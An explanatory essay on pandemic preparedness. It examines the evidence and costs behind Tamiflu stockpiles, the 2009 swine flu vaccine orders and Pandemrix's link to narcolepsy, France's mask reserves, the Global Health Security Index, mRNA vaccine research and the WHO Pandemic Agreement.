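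In 2008, officials wrote a business case for stockpiling enough antivirals to cover 80 percent of the population. They calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs even if pandemics came once a century instead of once every 33 years. But they assumed that antivirals would cut both deaths and hospital admissions by 40 to 50 percent. The Cabinet Office had found no published evidence of any effect on deaths. The government's scientific advisers inferred one from studies of complications and from an unpublished analysis of American insurance claims presented at a conference in Malta. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later complained that the case rested on judgement instead of evidence, according to Chemistry World's *UK committee asks government to think again on Tamiflu*.

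Between 2006 and 2013 Britain spent £424 million on almost 40 million units of Tamiflu, and another £136 million on Relenza in case the virus became resistant to Tamiflu. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu before the 2009 pandemic. CEBM's *The BMJ and Cochrane call on government and health policy decision makers* puts American spending on antivirals at over $1.3 billion, which seems to include drug development.

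British patients used 2.4 million units of Tamiflu in the four years from 2009, while the health department wrote off 10 million. Some waste is normal because drugs expire and pandemics are rare, but the National Audit Office found that 6.5 million of the units written off, worth £74 million, had not expired. The department had sent them out during the 2009 pandemic and could not confirm that local health services had stored them properly. Better records would have saved about a sixth of what Britain spent on the drug.

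The size of the stockpile is harder to defend than the decision to have one. In the department's own model, covering half of the population brought little more benefit than covering a quarter, because doctors would treat the people at greatest risk first. The department still kept enough for half because it doubted that doctors could identify those people in time, and it wanted to reassure the public that everyone who fell ill could have the drug. The auditors accepted this reasoning and thought a stockpile was probably justified even on more cautious estimates of the drug's effects.

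### How researchers got the trial reports

Most claims that Tamiflu prevented complications came from one paper. In 2003 Kaiser and colleagues, sponsored by Roche, combined ten of the company's trials and concluded that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials but required the label to state that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications. The US health department, which includes the FDA, nevertheless continued to claim that the drug would save lives.

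Cochrane, an international non-profit that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the 2003 paper too. In 2009, while its reviewers were updating their work, a reader pointed out that eight of the ten trials had never been published. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. According to Doshi and colleagues, the company offered a contract that required the reviewers to keep both the data and the contract secret, and they refused to sign it. In December 2009 Roche promised in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to release "full study reports" within days. It sent about 3,200 pages, which covered only parts of the ten reports, and gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest.

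The reviewers then used a freedom-of-information request to get tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency. They learned that the agency lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. GSK released its reports on Relenza in early 2013, and Roche had complied by that September, according to Torjesen (2014), in *Cochrane review questions effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*. The effort took four and a half years and produced more than 160,000 pages, and by the time it ended Britain had spent its £424 million.

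### What the trials showed

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) analysed 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, and 26 of Relenza. In adults, Tamiflu cut the time until symptoms first eased from 7 days to 6.3, a difference of 16.8 hours. It also caused vomiting in about one extra patient in 22. When healthy people took it as a precaution, it prevented flu symptoms in about 3 in 100 of them.

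The trials showed no significant effect on hospital admissions among adults. The estimate was close to zero but compatible with a rise or fall of up to nearly one percentage point. Fewer than 2 percent of these patients went to hospital, so a one-point drop could halve admissions. Some participants reported less pneumonia, but the benefit was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, and none of the treatment trials confirmed the diagnosis with X-rays.

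Many flu researchers objected that the trials were too small to settle whether the drug prevents serious illness, according to Nature's *Tamiflu report comes under fire*. Most of the trials had enrolled healthy adults with seasonal flu, as Peter Openshaw of Imperial College London noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza*. Suppose one in 1,000 such adults would die without treatment and the drug prevented a fifth of these deaths. With about 4,800 people in each group, the expected result would be around five deaths without the drug and four with it, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The objection is correct, but it also means that the trials could not have supported the 40 to 50 percent in the business case.

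Later analyses of milder cases reached different conclusions about hospital admissions. Dobson, Whitley and Pocock (2015), with funding from Roche, counted only patients with confirmed flu and found that Tamiflu cut their admissions by more than half. In 2023 Hanula and colleagues pooled 15 trials of outpatients and found no clear reduction in admissions. A large European trial in 2020 found that patients given Tamiflu by family doctors recovered about a day sooner, and older, sicker patients two to three days sooner. This is a real benefit, but it was not why governments had spent hundreds of millions on the drug.

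### Does Tamiflu prevent deaths?

The best evidence that Tamiflu reduces deaths came from hospital records. Muthuri, Myles and colleagues combined studies from the 2009 pandemic in *Impact of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Treatment on Outcomes of Public Health Importance* (2012). They found fewer deaths among treated patients, although the overall difference could have been due to chance. In 2014 the same group, again with funding from Roche, pooled individual records of more than 29,000 hospital patients. Treatment was associated with 19 percent lower odds of death (95 percent confidence interval, 7 to 30 percent), according to the *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness of neuraminidase inhibitors*. The association was stronger for patients treated early.

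However, doctors had chosen whom to treat, and the timing of treatment can also create a misleading result. A patient who dies before receiving the drug is recorded as an untreated death, while anyone treated must have survived long enough to receive it. Treated patients would therefore appear to do better even if the drug had no effect. *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A* (Wolkewitz and Schumacher, 2016) reanalysed 1,391 British cases with methods that avoid this error. It found no direct effect on the death rate, although treated patients left hospital about three days earlier. The mortality estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a substantial benefit or a substantial harm.

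Only randomised trials in very sick patients could settle the question, and for years there were hardly any. *Antivirals for treatment of severe influenza*, a 2024 review of randomised trials, found that the drugs' effect on deaths was very uncertain. Its evidence on whether Tamiflu prevents deaths came from 74 patients, according to Sandercock (2026), who chairs the committee monitoring the British trial RECOVERY. WHO moved Tamiflu to a lower category of its essential medicines list in 2017. In its 2024 guidelines, it advised against the drug for mild flu but conditionally recommended it for severe cases.

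In June 2026 an international trial, REMAP-CAP, reported the first sizeable randomised comparison of Tamiflu with no antiviral in critically ill patients. Pain's blog post *Tamiflu = Oseltamivir “Gold Standard” Deaths Study*, which is hostile to the drug, reprints the abstract of the trial's preprint. Within 90 days, 17 of the 124 patients given no antiviral had died (14 percent), compared with 62 of the 318 given Tamiflu for five or ten days (19 percent). After statistical adjustment, the odds of death were about twice as high with the drug.

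The result is alarming but rests on few deaths. If seven more untreated patients had died, the difference would have disappeared. The unadjusted figures imply that the odds rose by roughly 50 percent, so much of the reported doubling depends on the adjustment. According to The SGEM (2026), a review by emergency physicians, doctors and patients knew who was receiving the drug, and some hospitals would not offer the option of no antiviral because their doctors were already convinced that patients needed one.

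After its monitoring committee examined the new data, the RECOVERY trial decided to keep enrolling critically ill patients (*RECOVERY continues to include critically ill patients in influenza antiviral comparisons*, 2026). Its own Tamiflu comparison had 458 patients in May 2026. Tamiflu might still work better when started early, before patients reach hospital. *Association of antiviral use for influenza among non-severe cases with subsequent hospitalization* (2026), which drew on records of about a million outpatients, linked antivirals to fewer admissions and deaths, but people who get treated promptly may differ in other ways from those who don't.

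### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government pays £500 million for a stockpile that lasts ten years, and that the chance of a pandemic is 3 percent a year. The chance that at least one occurs before the drugs expire is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 0.26$$

The stockpile has a 26 percent chance of being used and is worth nothing otherwise. To justify its £500 million cost, it must be worth about £1.9 billion if the government uses it (£500 million ÷ 0.26), ignoring discounting.

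To convert this into deaths, the government needs to put a value on preventing each one. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* (Watson, Chen and colleagues, 2017) estimates that a pandemic death takes away 15.2 years of healthy life on average, and values each year at £20,000. That makes £304,000 per death, so the drug would have to prevent about 6,250 deaths. The less effective the drug is, the deadlier the pandemic would have to be for it to prevent that many, even if everyone who would die without the drug could receive it.

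| Assumed reduction in deaths | Deaths without the drug needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 45%, the middle of the range in the British business case | 14,000 |
| 17%, the hospital records at face value | 37,000 |
| 11%, after Watson and colleagues' correction for bias | 57,000 |
| None | The stockpile never pays |

The 1957 pandemic killed about 33,000 people in Britain, and the 1918 pandemic killed about 228,000. If the drug were 45 percent effective, the stockpile would repay its cost in a pandemic as deadly as either, but at 11 percent it would do so only in one like 1918. In 2009, when 457 people died in the UK, even a perfect drug would not have repaid its cost. Placing a higher value on each life would lower the number of deaths needed to justify the stockpile. At £2 million per death, roughly the figure British transport planners use for road safety, the threshold of 57,000 deaths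 falls to about 8,600.

Watson and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using past pandemics to simulate many possible future ones. They asked five reviewers to judge how much the hospital records exaggerated the drug's effect, and reduced their estimate of it accordingly. A £560 million stockpile then had an expected net benefit of £444 million. But it lost money in 77 percent of simulations, and the median result was a loss of the entire £560 million. The average was positive only because of a few simulated pandemics that were catastrophic. A Tamiflu stockpile is therefore insurance and fails any strict no-regrets test.

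Their recommendation also depended on the drug reaching patients. If only half of those in hospital received it, the expected benefit became a loss of £58 million. They suggested that a government accepting only the evidence from hospital patients could buy a far smaller stock, since an outbreak infecting a quarter of British adults might send only about 60,000 of them to hospital. If REMAP-CAP's findings are right, the drug harms the sickest of those patients, which undermines a plan that looked sensible in 2017. The case for a stockpile would then rest on early treatment, which no trial has shown to reduce deaths.

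Buying some Tamiflu in 2005 was still reasonable. H5N1 was killing many of the people it infected, the drug had a plausible mechanism, and there was little else to buy. Paying for two decades of stockpiles without a large independent trial was a worse decision. In 2009 British doctors gave the drug to more than a million people, and a trial that randomised a small fraction of the hospital patients might have shown whether it worked. The National Audit Office recommended in 2013 that the Department of Health commission independent research if necessary. By then many doctors believed that withholding the drug was unethical, which made a trial harder to run.

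### The 2009 vaccine orders

Some governments, including Britain's and Germany's, had also signed vaccine contracts before 2009 that reserved a manufacturer's capacity and would take effect once WHO declared a pandemic. A new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. Early reports from Mexico suggested that the virus killed many of the people it infected, but by late summer it was clear that most cases were mild.

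| Country | Initial order | Doses bought in the end | Doses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 94 million | 44 million | About 6 million |
| Germany | 50 million | 34 million | About 6 million |
| United Kingdom | Two doses for every resident | About 35 million from GSK, the main supplier | About 6 million |

Officials had ordered so much because they expected everyone to need two doses. Trials that autumn showed that one was enough for most people, which halved the requirement. Demand was also weak because the vaccine arrived in October and November, when many people had already caught the virus or stopped worrying about it. France weakened demand further by sending people to special vaccination centres instead of their own doctors. German states were left with about 29 million doses that had cost them €239 million, and they burned many of them.

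Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response for the government in 2010, put its total cost at £1.2 billion, including earlier preparations. She judged the response proportionate overall but noted that the GSK contract had no break clause allowing the government to cancel. The contract with a second supplier, Baxter, had one, and Britain used it. Suppose an order costs £600 million and the manufacturer charges another £60 million for the right to cancel half of it. Using the clause saves £300 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of cancelling is above one in five. That chance was surely higher, given how little anyone knew about the virus. Manufacturers might have refused such terms in June 2009, when many countries were competing for the same vaccine, but governments were in a stronger position when they signed the advance contracts.

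### The conflict-of-interest charges

The unused doses made people suspect that WHO had exaggerated the danger to help drug companies. Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, accused WHO of secrecy and poor judgement in a June 2010 report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The same month, the *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that three scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on antivirals had taken payments from Roche or GSK for other work. British officials had relied on that guidance when they chose Tamiflu. WHO also refused for more than a year to name the members of the committee that advised it on declaring a pandemic, saying that this protected them from pressure.

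Critics also noticed that in May 2009 WHO had removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". They concluded that WHO had changed the definition so that a mild virus would qualify.

An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, answered these charges in May 2011. It found no evidence of misconduct or of commercial influence on the decision to declare a pandemic. WHO's formal criteria were based on how far a virus had spread, and H1N1 clearly met them. But the committee criticised WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret, disclosing their interests poorly and failing to explain that a pandemic could be mild.

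The committee could not rule out that payments influenced someone's advice, and some of the secrecy was indefensible. But honest advisers applying the published criteria would have triggered the same excess purchases, because governments had signed contracts that took effect when a virus spread widely, whether or not it was dangerous. A contract could instead have committed a government to a small first order and made larger orders depend on early estimates of the death rate.

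### Pandemrix and narcolepsy

Most of the British and German doses were Pandemrix, a GSK vaccine with an added ingredient to strengthen the immune response. More than 30 million Europeans received it. In August 2010 doctors in Sweden and Finland reported an unusually high number of children with narcolepsy, a lifelong disorder that causes people to fall asleep suddenly and sometimes causes sudden muscle weakness.

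Finnish researchers estimated that vaccinated people aged 4 to 19 were about 13 times as likely to develop narcolepsy as unvaccinated people of the same age, or one extra case for every 16,000 vaccinated. Miller and colleagues (2013) found a similar relative increase in English children but a lower absolute risk, about one case per 52,000 to 57,500 doses. Publicity may have led doctors to diagnose vaccinated children sooner, which would inflate the estimates, but the link remained strong after researchers tried to allow for this. How the vaccine caused narcolepsy is less certain. Almost all of the affected children had a particular immune-system gene. The virus itself may also be able to trigger the disorder, since narcolepsy increased in China after the pandemic even though few of the patients had been vaccinated.

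These are small risks, but the virus also posed a small risk to most children. It killed 70 children in England, or about 6 per million. The English estimate implies about 18 cases of narcolepsy per million doses, and the Finnish one about 60. Death is worse than narcolepsy, and the vaccine also prevented hospital admissions. For children with serious existing illnesses, who were far more likely to die of flu, vaccination was probably still a good choice. For a healthy Finnish teenager, it may well have done more harm than good. Officials could not have known this from the clinical trials. At the Finnish rate, a trial that vaccinated 5,000 children would have produced about 0.3 cases on average.

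### The swine flu programme of 1976

American officials had already seen a rare side effect end a rushed vaccination campaign. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. The virus had infected more than 200 soldiers there. The head of the federal Center for Disease Control proposed vaccinating the whole country, and President Ford announced the plan on 24 March. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so Congress made the federal government responsible for claims.

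Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people by mid-December. Officials then stopped it because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Epidemiologists later attributed about one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the programme, or some 400 in all. The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix, so the programme had no health benefit to offset these cases.

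In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg (who later led the 2011 review) faulted the programme's officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it, and for not agreeing beforehand what evidence would make them stop. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, suggested during 1976 that the government store the swine flu vaccine until the virus reappeared. That would have cost almost as much, because manufacturing was a large part of the expense, but it would have prevented nearly all of the paralysis. The risk of waiting was that flu can spread through a country faster than health workers can vaccinate people.

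European governments had a better reason to vaccinate in 2009, since the virus had already reached them. But they could have offered the vaccine first to people at high risk and waited for safety reports before extending it to healthy children. Britain came closer to this than Finland did, because it offered the vaccine mainly to pregnant women, health workers and people with existing illnesses, although it also included children under five.

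### France's masks

In 2009 France also had a stockpile of about a billion surgical masks, which mainly stop the wearer from infecting others, and several hundred million tighter-fitting FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer. When Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, the state had 117 million surgical masks and no FFP2 masks.

Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister who had ordered the masks and the 94 million vaccine doses, faced jokes and parliamentary criticism for years. She and others argue that her successors came to fear overspending more than underpreparing. The budget of the agency that managed the reserve fell sharply after 2010. In 2013 the government made employers, including hospitals, responsible for supplying their staff with FFP2 masks. The state then let its own stock expire without checking that hospitals had bought replacements.

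The surgical masks suggest a different explanation. France still had about 750 million at the end of 2017, eight years after the supposed change of attitude. Tests in 2018 found that most failed current standards, and officials began to destroy them. An expert group advised keeping about a billion, but the director-general of health, Jérôme Salomon, ordered at most 100 million. A Senate inquiry blamed him for this in December 2020. Salomon's supporters could reply that the masks were old and that planners expected to order more from China when needed.

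The criticism of 2009 probably contributed to the budget cuts and perhaps to the loss of the FFP2 masks, but the evidence is mostly timing and the testimony of people defending their own records. The criticism explains much less of what happened in 2018. In any case, the lesson officials drew from the vaccine orders did not apply to masks. Surgical masks cost a few cents each before 2020, so France could have replaced all one billion masks for tens of millions of euros, a small fraction of what it spent on the 2009 vaccination campaign. Hospitals also use surgical masks every day, so if they had drawn their ordinary supplies from the reserve and replaced what they took, few of the masks would have expired.

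## Did general pandemic preparedness help against Covid-19?

Some pandemic plans and stocks suit one named threat, while other preparations are useful against many. Tamiflu, for example, works only against influenza. Masks can slow the spread of many respiratory viruses, and laboratories, trained staff and vaccine techniques are also useful against a range of diseases. When a new coronavirus appeared in China in late 2019, Britain had a detailed plan for pandemic flu, and an international ranking had just placed the United States and Britain first and second for general preparedness. Both countries then lost far more people than some that ranked well below them. Yet researchers designed an effective vaccine within days, using techniques they had developed for other diseases.

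### Britain's plan for influenza

In July 2024 Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Ireland, *UK Government ‘failed citizens’ with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*, 2024). Many had assumed that Britain was, in the words of her report, "one of the best-prepared countries in the world" (quoted in VaccineNation, *UK COVID-19 Inquiry demands fundamental change*).

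Britain's pandemic plan dated from 2011 and assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths until a vaccine arrived. That makes some sense for flu, because people can infect others within about two days of catching it. But in 2003 governments had stopped SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people, by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Britain had no plan for doing this on a large scale.

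The UK rehearsed for a severe flu pandemic in October 2016. More than 950 people took part in the three-day simulation, Exercise Cygnus, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). The scenario started in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread and no vaccine had arrived. The exercise did not cover how to prevent widespread transmission, or any pandemic other than flu, according to the UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus*.

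Planners had good reason to put flu first, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but they were wrong to expect so little harm from other diseases. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than pandemic flu might kill up to 100 people, although SARS had already killed several times that number worldwide.

The choice of scenario was only part of the problem. In February 2016 officials had also rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, and participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Cygnus, partly because it had moved staff to plan for a no-deal Brexit.

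South Korea had a plan that fitted Covid-19 better. After a MERS outbreak of 186 cases in 2015, it changed its laws so that companies could supply new tests quickly and officials could trace contacts through phone and card records. It recorded about 900 Covid deaths in 2020, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is about 30 percent larger. The plan can't explain the whole difference, because South Koreans were also more used to wearing masks, and many Britons might have objected to so much surveillance.

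Britain reused some of its flu planning for Covid-19. Ministers based the Coronavirus Act 2020 partly on a bill that officials had drafted for a flu pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) made ten recommendations, including a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held one in autumn 2025. Such exercises will help more if the scenarios vary and officials carry out the resulting recommendations.

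### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index was meant to measure general capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, published it in October 2019 with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, on subjects such as laboratories, emergency plans and political risks. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, according to NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19*, and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand, which kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021, came 35th.

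Early comparisons suggested that better-prepared countries did worse. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found a weak positive correlation of 0.31 between index scores and deaths per million. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship changed over time in major European Union countries and Britain. Higher scores were associated with more deaths early on, had no correlation with deaths by the end of 2020, and were associated with fewer deaths by July 2021.

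Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries more carefully in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, using estimates of total infections and deaths up to September 2021, including those that governments had missed. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and income, and fatality rates (deaths per infection) for factors such as age and obesity. They then tested whether the adjusted rates varied with 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health care and ten of social and political conditions.

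None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link with infections or fatality rates. Trust had a much stronger link with infections. If that link was causal, raising every country's trust between people to at least Denmark's level would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 percent. Neither kind of trust predicted the fatality rate. Differences in age explained nearly half of the variation in that rate.

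This evidence doesn't establish that governments should have invested in trust instead of laboratories. Trusting societies also tend to be more equal and less corrupt, which may explain some of their better results. Some of the trust surveys ran until 2021, so a successful response may have increased trust. About 60 percent of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

The method may also have understated the benefit of preparedness. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted infection rates for income but compared them with unadjusted index scores, and rich countries usually score higher. If income accounted for 40 percent of the variation in scores, a simple version of this procedure would capture only about 60 percent of the index's true effect. It would also understate the effect of trust if trust rises with income.

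### Counting the dead

Well-prepared countries also count a larger share of their cases and deaths, which makes them look worse in official figures. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 percent of their Covid deaths, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded about 9 percent.

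Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the same modelling group as Bollyky and colleagues, but included income and index scores in one calculation. Where scores were 10 percent higher, infections were about 13 percent lower after 100 days and age-adjusted deaths about 16 percent lower. After 300 days, infections were about 9 percent lower and deaths about 10 percent lower, though the difference in deaths could be due to chance. According to a summary by the GHS Index, an earlier paper by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (2023), also linked greater capacity with lower mortality.

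Some of these researchers helped produce the index, and the 2024 analysis mainly used its 2021 edition, which includes information from after the pandemic began. Much of the mortality data also came from models, because many countries recorded few of their deaths. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for modelled deaths by studying 59 countries with complete monthly death records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores again had fewer excess deaths, but the link was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. Smaller groups make any link harder to detect, but the result suggests that the overall score partly reflects wealth.

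### Capacity and its use

NTI, which helped create the index, replies that it measures a country's capacities and doesn't predict what its leaders will do. NTI points out that South Korea and Thailand had similar capacities to the United States but used them much better. The United States also received the index's lowest possible score for public confidence in government.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had excellent laboratories, but the test kits it sent out in February 2020 were faulty. Federal rules then kept other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. South Korea had approved a commercial test on 4 February.

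The reply is fair, but it exposes a weakness in the ranking. An index that averages scores lets good laboratories make up for low public confidence. Suppose country A scores 90 percent for capacity and 30 percent for its ability to use that capacity, while country B scores 55 percent for both. A has the higher average, 60 to 55. But if the second score determines how much of the capacity works, the two scores should be multiplied, which gives A 27 percent and B about 30. To judge its readiness, a government should therefore test its staff and leaders in realistic exercises as well as count its laboratories.

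### Research that fitted a new virus

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for a harmless piece of a virus, so the body makes that piece and learns to recognise it. Early versions caused inflammation and broke down quickly. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the chemical building blocks of RNA reduced this inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny fat particles to carry RNA into cells, originally for drugs against genetic diseases.

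Vaccine designers also needed the right form of the spike, the protein a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry. The most useful antibodies recognise the original shape, but a spike made in a laboratory tends to change into the later one. In 2017 a team that included Jason McLellan and Barney Graham reported that replacing two amino acids in the MERS spike with proline, a stiffer amino acid, held it in the original shape. The same change worked in the spike of the Covid-19 virus.

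Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome on 11 January 2020. Moderna and US government researchers chose a vaccine sequence two days later and gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March. By November, large trials had shown that the Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. CureVac's vaccine, which used the stabilised spike and similar fat particles but not the chemically modified RNA, prevented only 48 percent of symptomatic cases. The modification was probably important, although CureVac also used a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants.

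Genomic surveillance, the regular sequencing of virus samples to track how they change, also helped. British scientists identified the faster-spreading Alpha variant in December 2020, and scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron in November 2021. Many researchers shared their sequences through GISAID, a database set up in 2008 for influenza.

### Hindsight and the failed candidates

Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had spent at least $337 million before the pandemic on research that contributed to mRNA vaccines. That figure understates what the vaccines cost, partly because it leaves out research that led nowhere. If a government spends $100 million on each of ten techniques and only one works, the success has cost it $1 billion. The government also spent far more on the vaccines during the pandemic, over $31 billion, mostly to buy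 doses.

We can avoid hindsight by looking at what funders chose before 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, started a programme for unknown diseases and promised a total of about $53 million in 2018 and 2019 to CureVac, Imperial College London and the University of Queensland. None of them produced a widely used Covid vaccine. Queensland's candidate caused false positive results in HIV tests. But CEPI had also supported a MERS vaccine from Oxford University, and Oxford used the same technique for the AstraZeneca vaccine, which reached more than 170 countries.

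Knowledgeable funders therefore could not tell which technique would succeed, but they were right to expect that some would. This is a reason to fund several at once and judge the return against their combined cost. That return was probably enormous. Researchers at Imperial estimated that Covid vaccines of all kinds prevented about 14 million Covid deaths in their first year. Even a much lower estimate by John Ioannidis and colleagues, 2.5 million deaths prevented by the end of 2024, would justify many failed projects.

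### Cancelled projects in the United States

On 5 August 2025 the US health department announced it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other methods, including vaccines made from whole viruses. The department had already cancelled an award to Moderna for a bird flu vaccine.

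Kennedy was right that protection against infection faded as the virus changed, but protection against severe illness lasted much longer. He also ignored how long vaccines take to make. Manufacturers grow most flu vaccine in eggs and need about six months to deliver a new one, which was too slow in 2009. mRNA companies now have products to sell and can pay for their own research, which is a better argument for cutting subsidies for seasonal vaccines, but few customers will buy a vaccine for a pandemic that hasn't started. CEPI agreed in December 2025 to provide up to $54 million for the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, so the work continued after the American decision but now depends on a smaller funder.

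### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Fast vaccine design depends on someone sharing the virus. Countries have reason to hesitate to share, because governments banned flights from southern Africa within days of the Omicron report, and poorer countries had waited months for vaccines. According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 partly to address this problem. Participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, and donate at least half of that.

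Governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Richer countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object that they could not hold anonymous users to any promise of vaccines (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*).

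Negotiators also disagree about which threats to cover. In September 2026 they were discussing a definition that included any pathogen able to spread between people and cause a pandemic emergency (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They were still considering a list of examples and an exclusion for influenza, which has its own sharing arrangement. A list would make duties clearer, but it would have to stay open to additions to cover a virus that nobody has found yet.

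The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds are due by March, and governments now aim to finish by May 2027. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine companies, left WHO in January 2026.

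### Flexible capacity and stockpiles

| Preparation | Original purpose | Use against Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamiflu | Influenza | None |
| Surgical masks | Influenza | Reduced spread |
| GISAID | Influenza | Shared virus sequences |
| Stabilised spike | MERS | Used in several leading vaccines |
| Fat particles | Drugs for genetic diseases | Delivered mRNA vaccines |

Most of these preparations began with a particular disease in mind, so targeting a specific threat does not make a project inflexible. Its flexibility depends on how many other threats it would also work against, which a funder could assess before paying for it. For example, it was clear from the start that Tamiflu would work only against influenza.

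A flu drug stockpile is sometimes a better purchase than flexible capacity. Suppose the stockpile would save 10,000 lives in a flu pandemic and none in any other, while a flexible vaccine programme costing the same would save 6,000 in any pandemic. The stockpile saves more lives on average if flu causes more than 60 percent of pandemics, which a planner in 2010 could reasonably have expected. But if the drug works only half as well as expected, the stockpile saves at most 5,000 lives, and the vaccine programme is better however common flu is. Britain was unsure how well Tamiflu worked, which was a reason to spend less on it and more on flexible capacity, even if the next pandemic was sure to be flu.

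Flexible capacity also takes time to produce results. The world had recorded about 1.8 million Covid deaths by the end of 2020, when vaccination had barely begun. Governments should therefore also stock masks and gowns, which work against many viruses and can be used from the first day. They should keep their laboratories and vaccine factories busy between pandemics, for example by sequencing seasonal flu, because idle facilities lose trained staff and their equipment ages.

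## Did biodefense and gain-of-function research lower pandemic risk?

After someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators in 2001, the US government greatly expanded biodefense, the research, stockpiles and laboratories meant to protect against biological attack. Officials expected this work to help against natural outbreaks too, and some of it did, providing laboratories and drugs that governments used against Covid-19. But the expansion also gave more people access to dangerous microbes, and investigators concluded that the anthrax had come from a biodefense laboratory. A separate dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Critics think that making a virus spread more easily could start a pandemic, even though the research is meant to help prevent one.

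### Spending after the anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people and killed five. US federal spending on bioweapons prevention and defence rose from $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $5.0 billion in 2002 and $5.6 billion in 2003, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group. Less than 2 percent of the money went to preventing attacks.

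*Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) puts civilian biodefense funding from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the president's request for the final year. About $64.9 billion of this, or 82 percent, was for programmes that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for any disaster. The remaining $13.9 billion was for biodefense alone, such as research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines.

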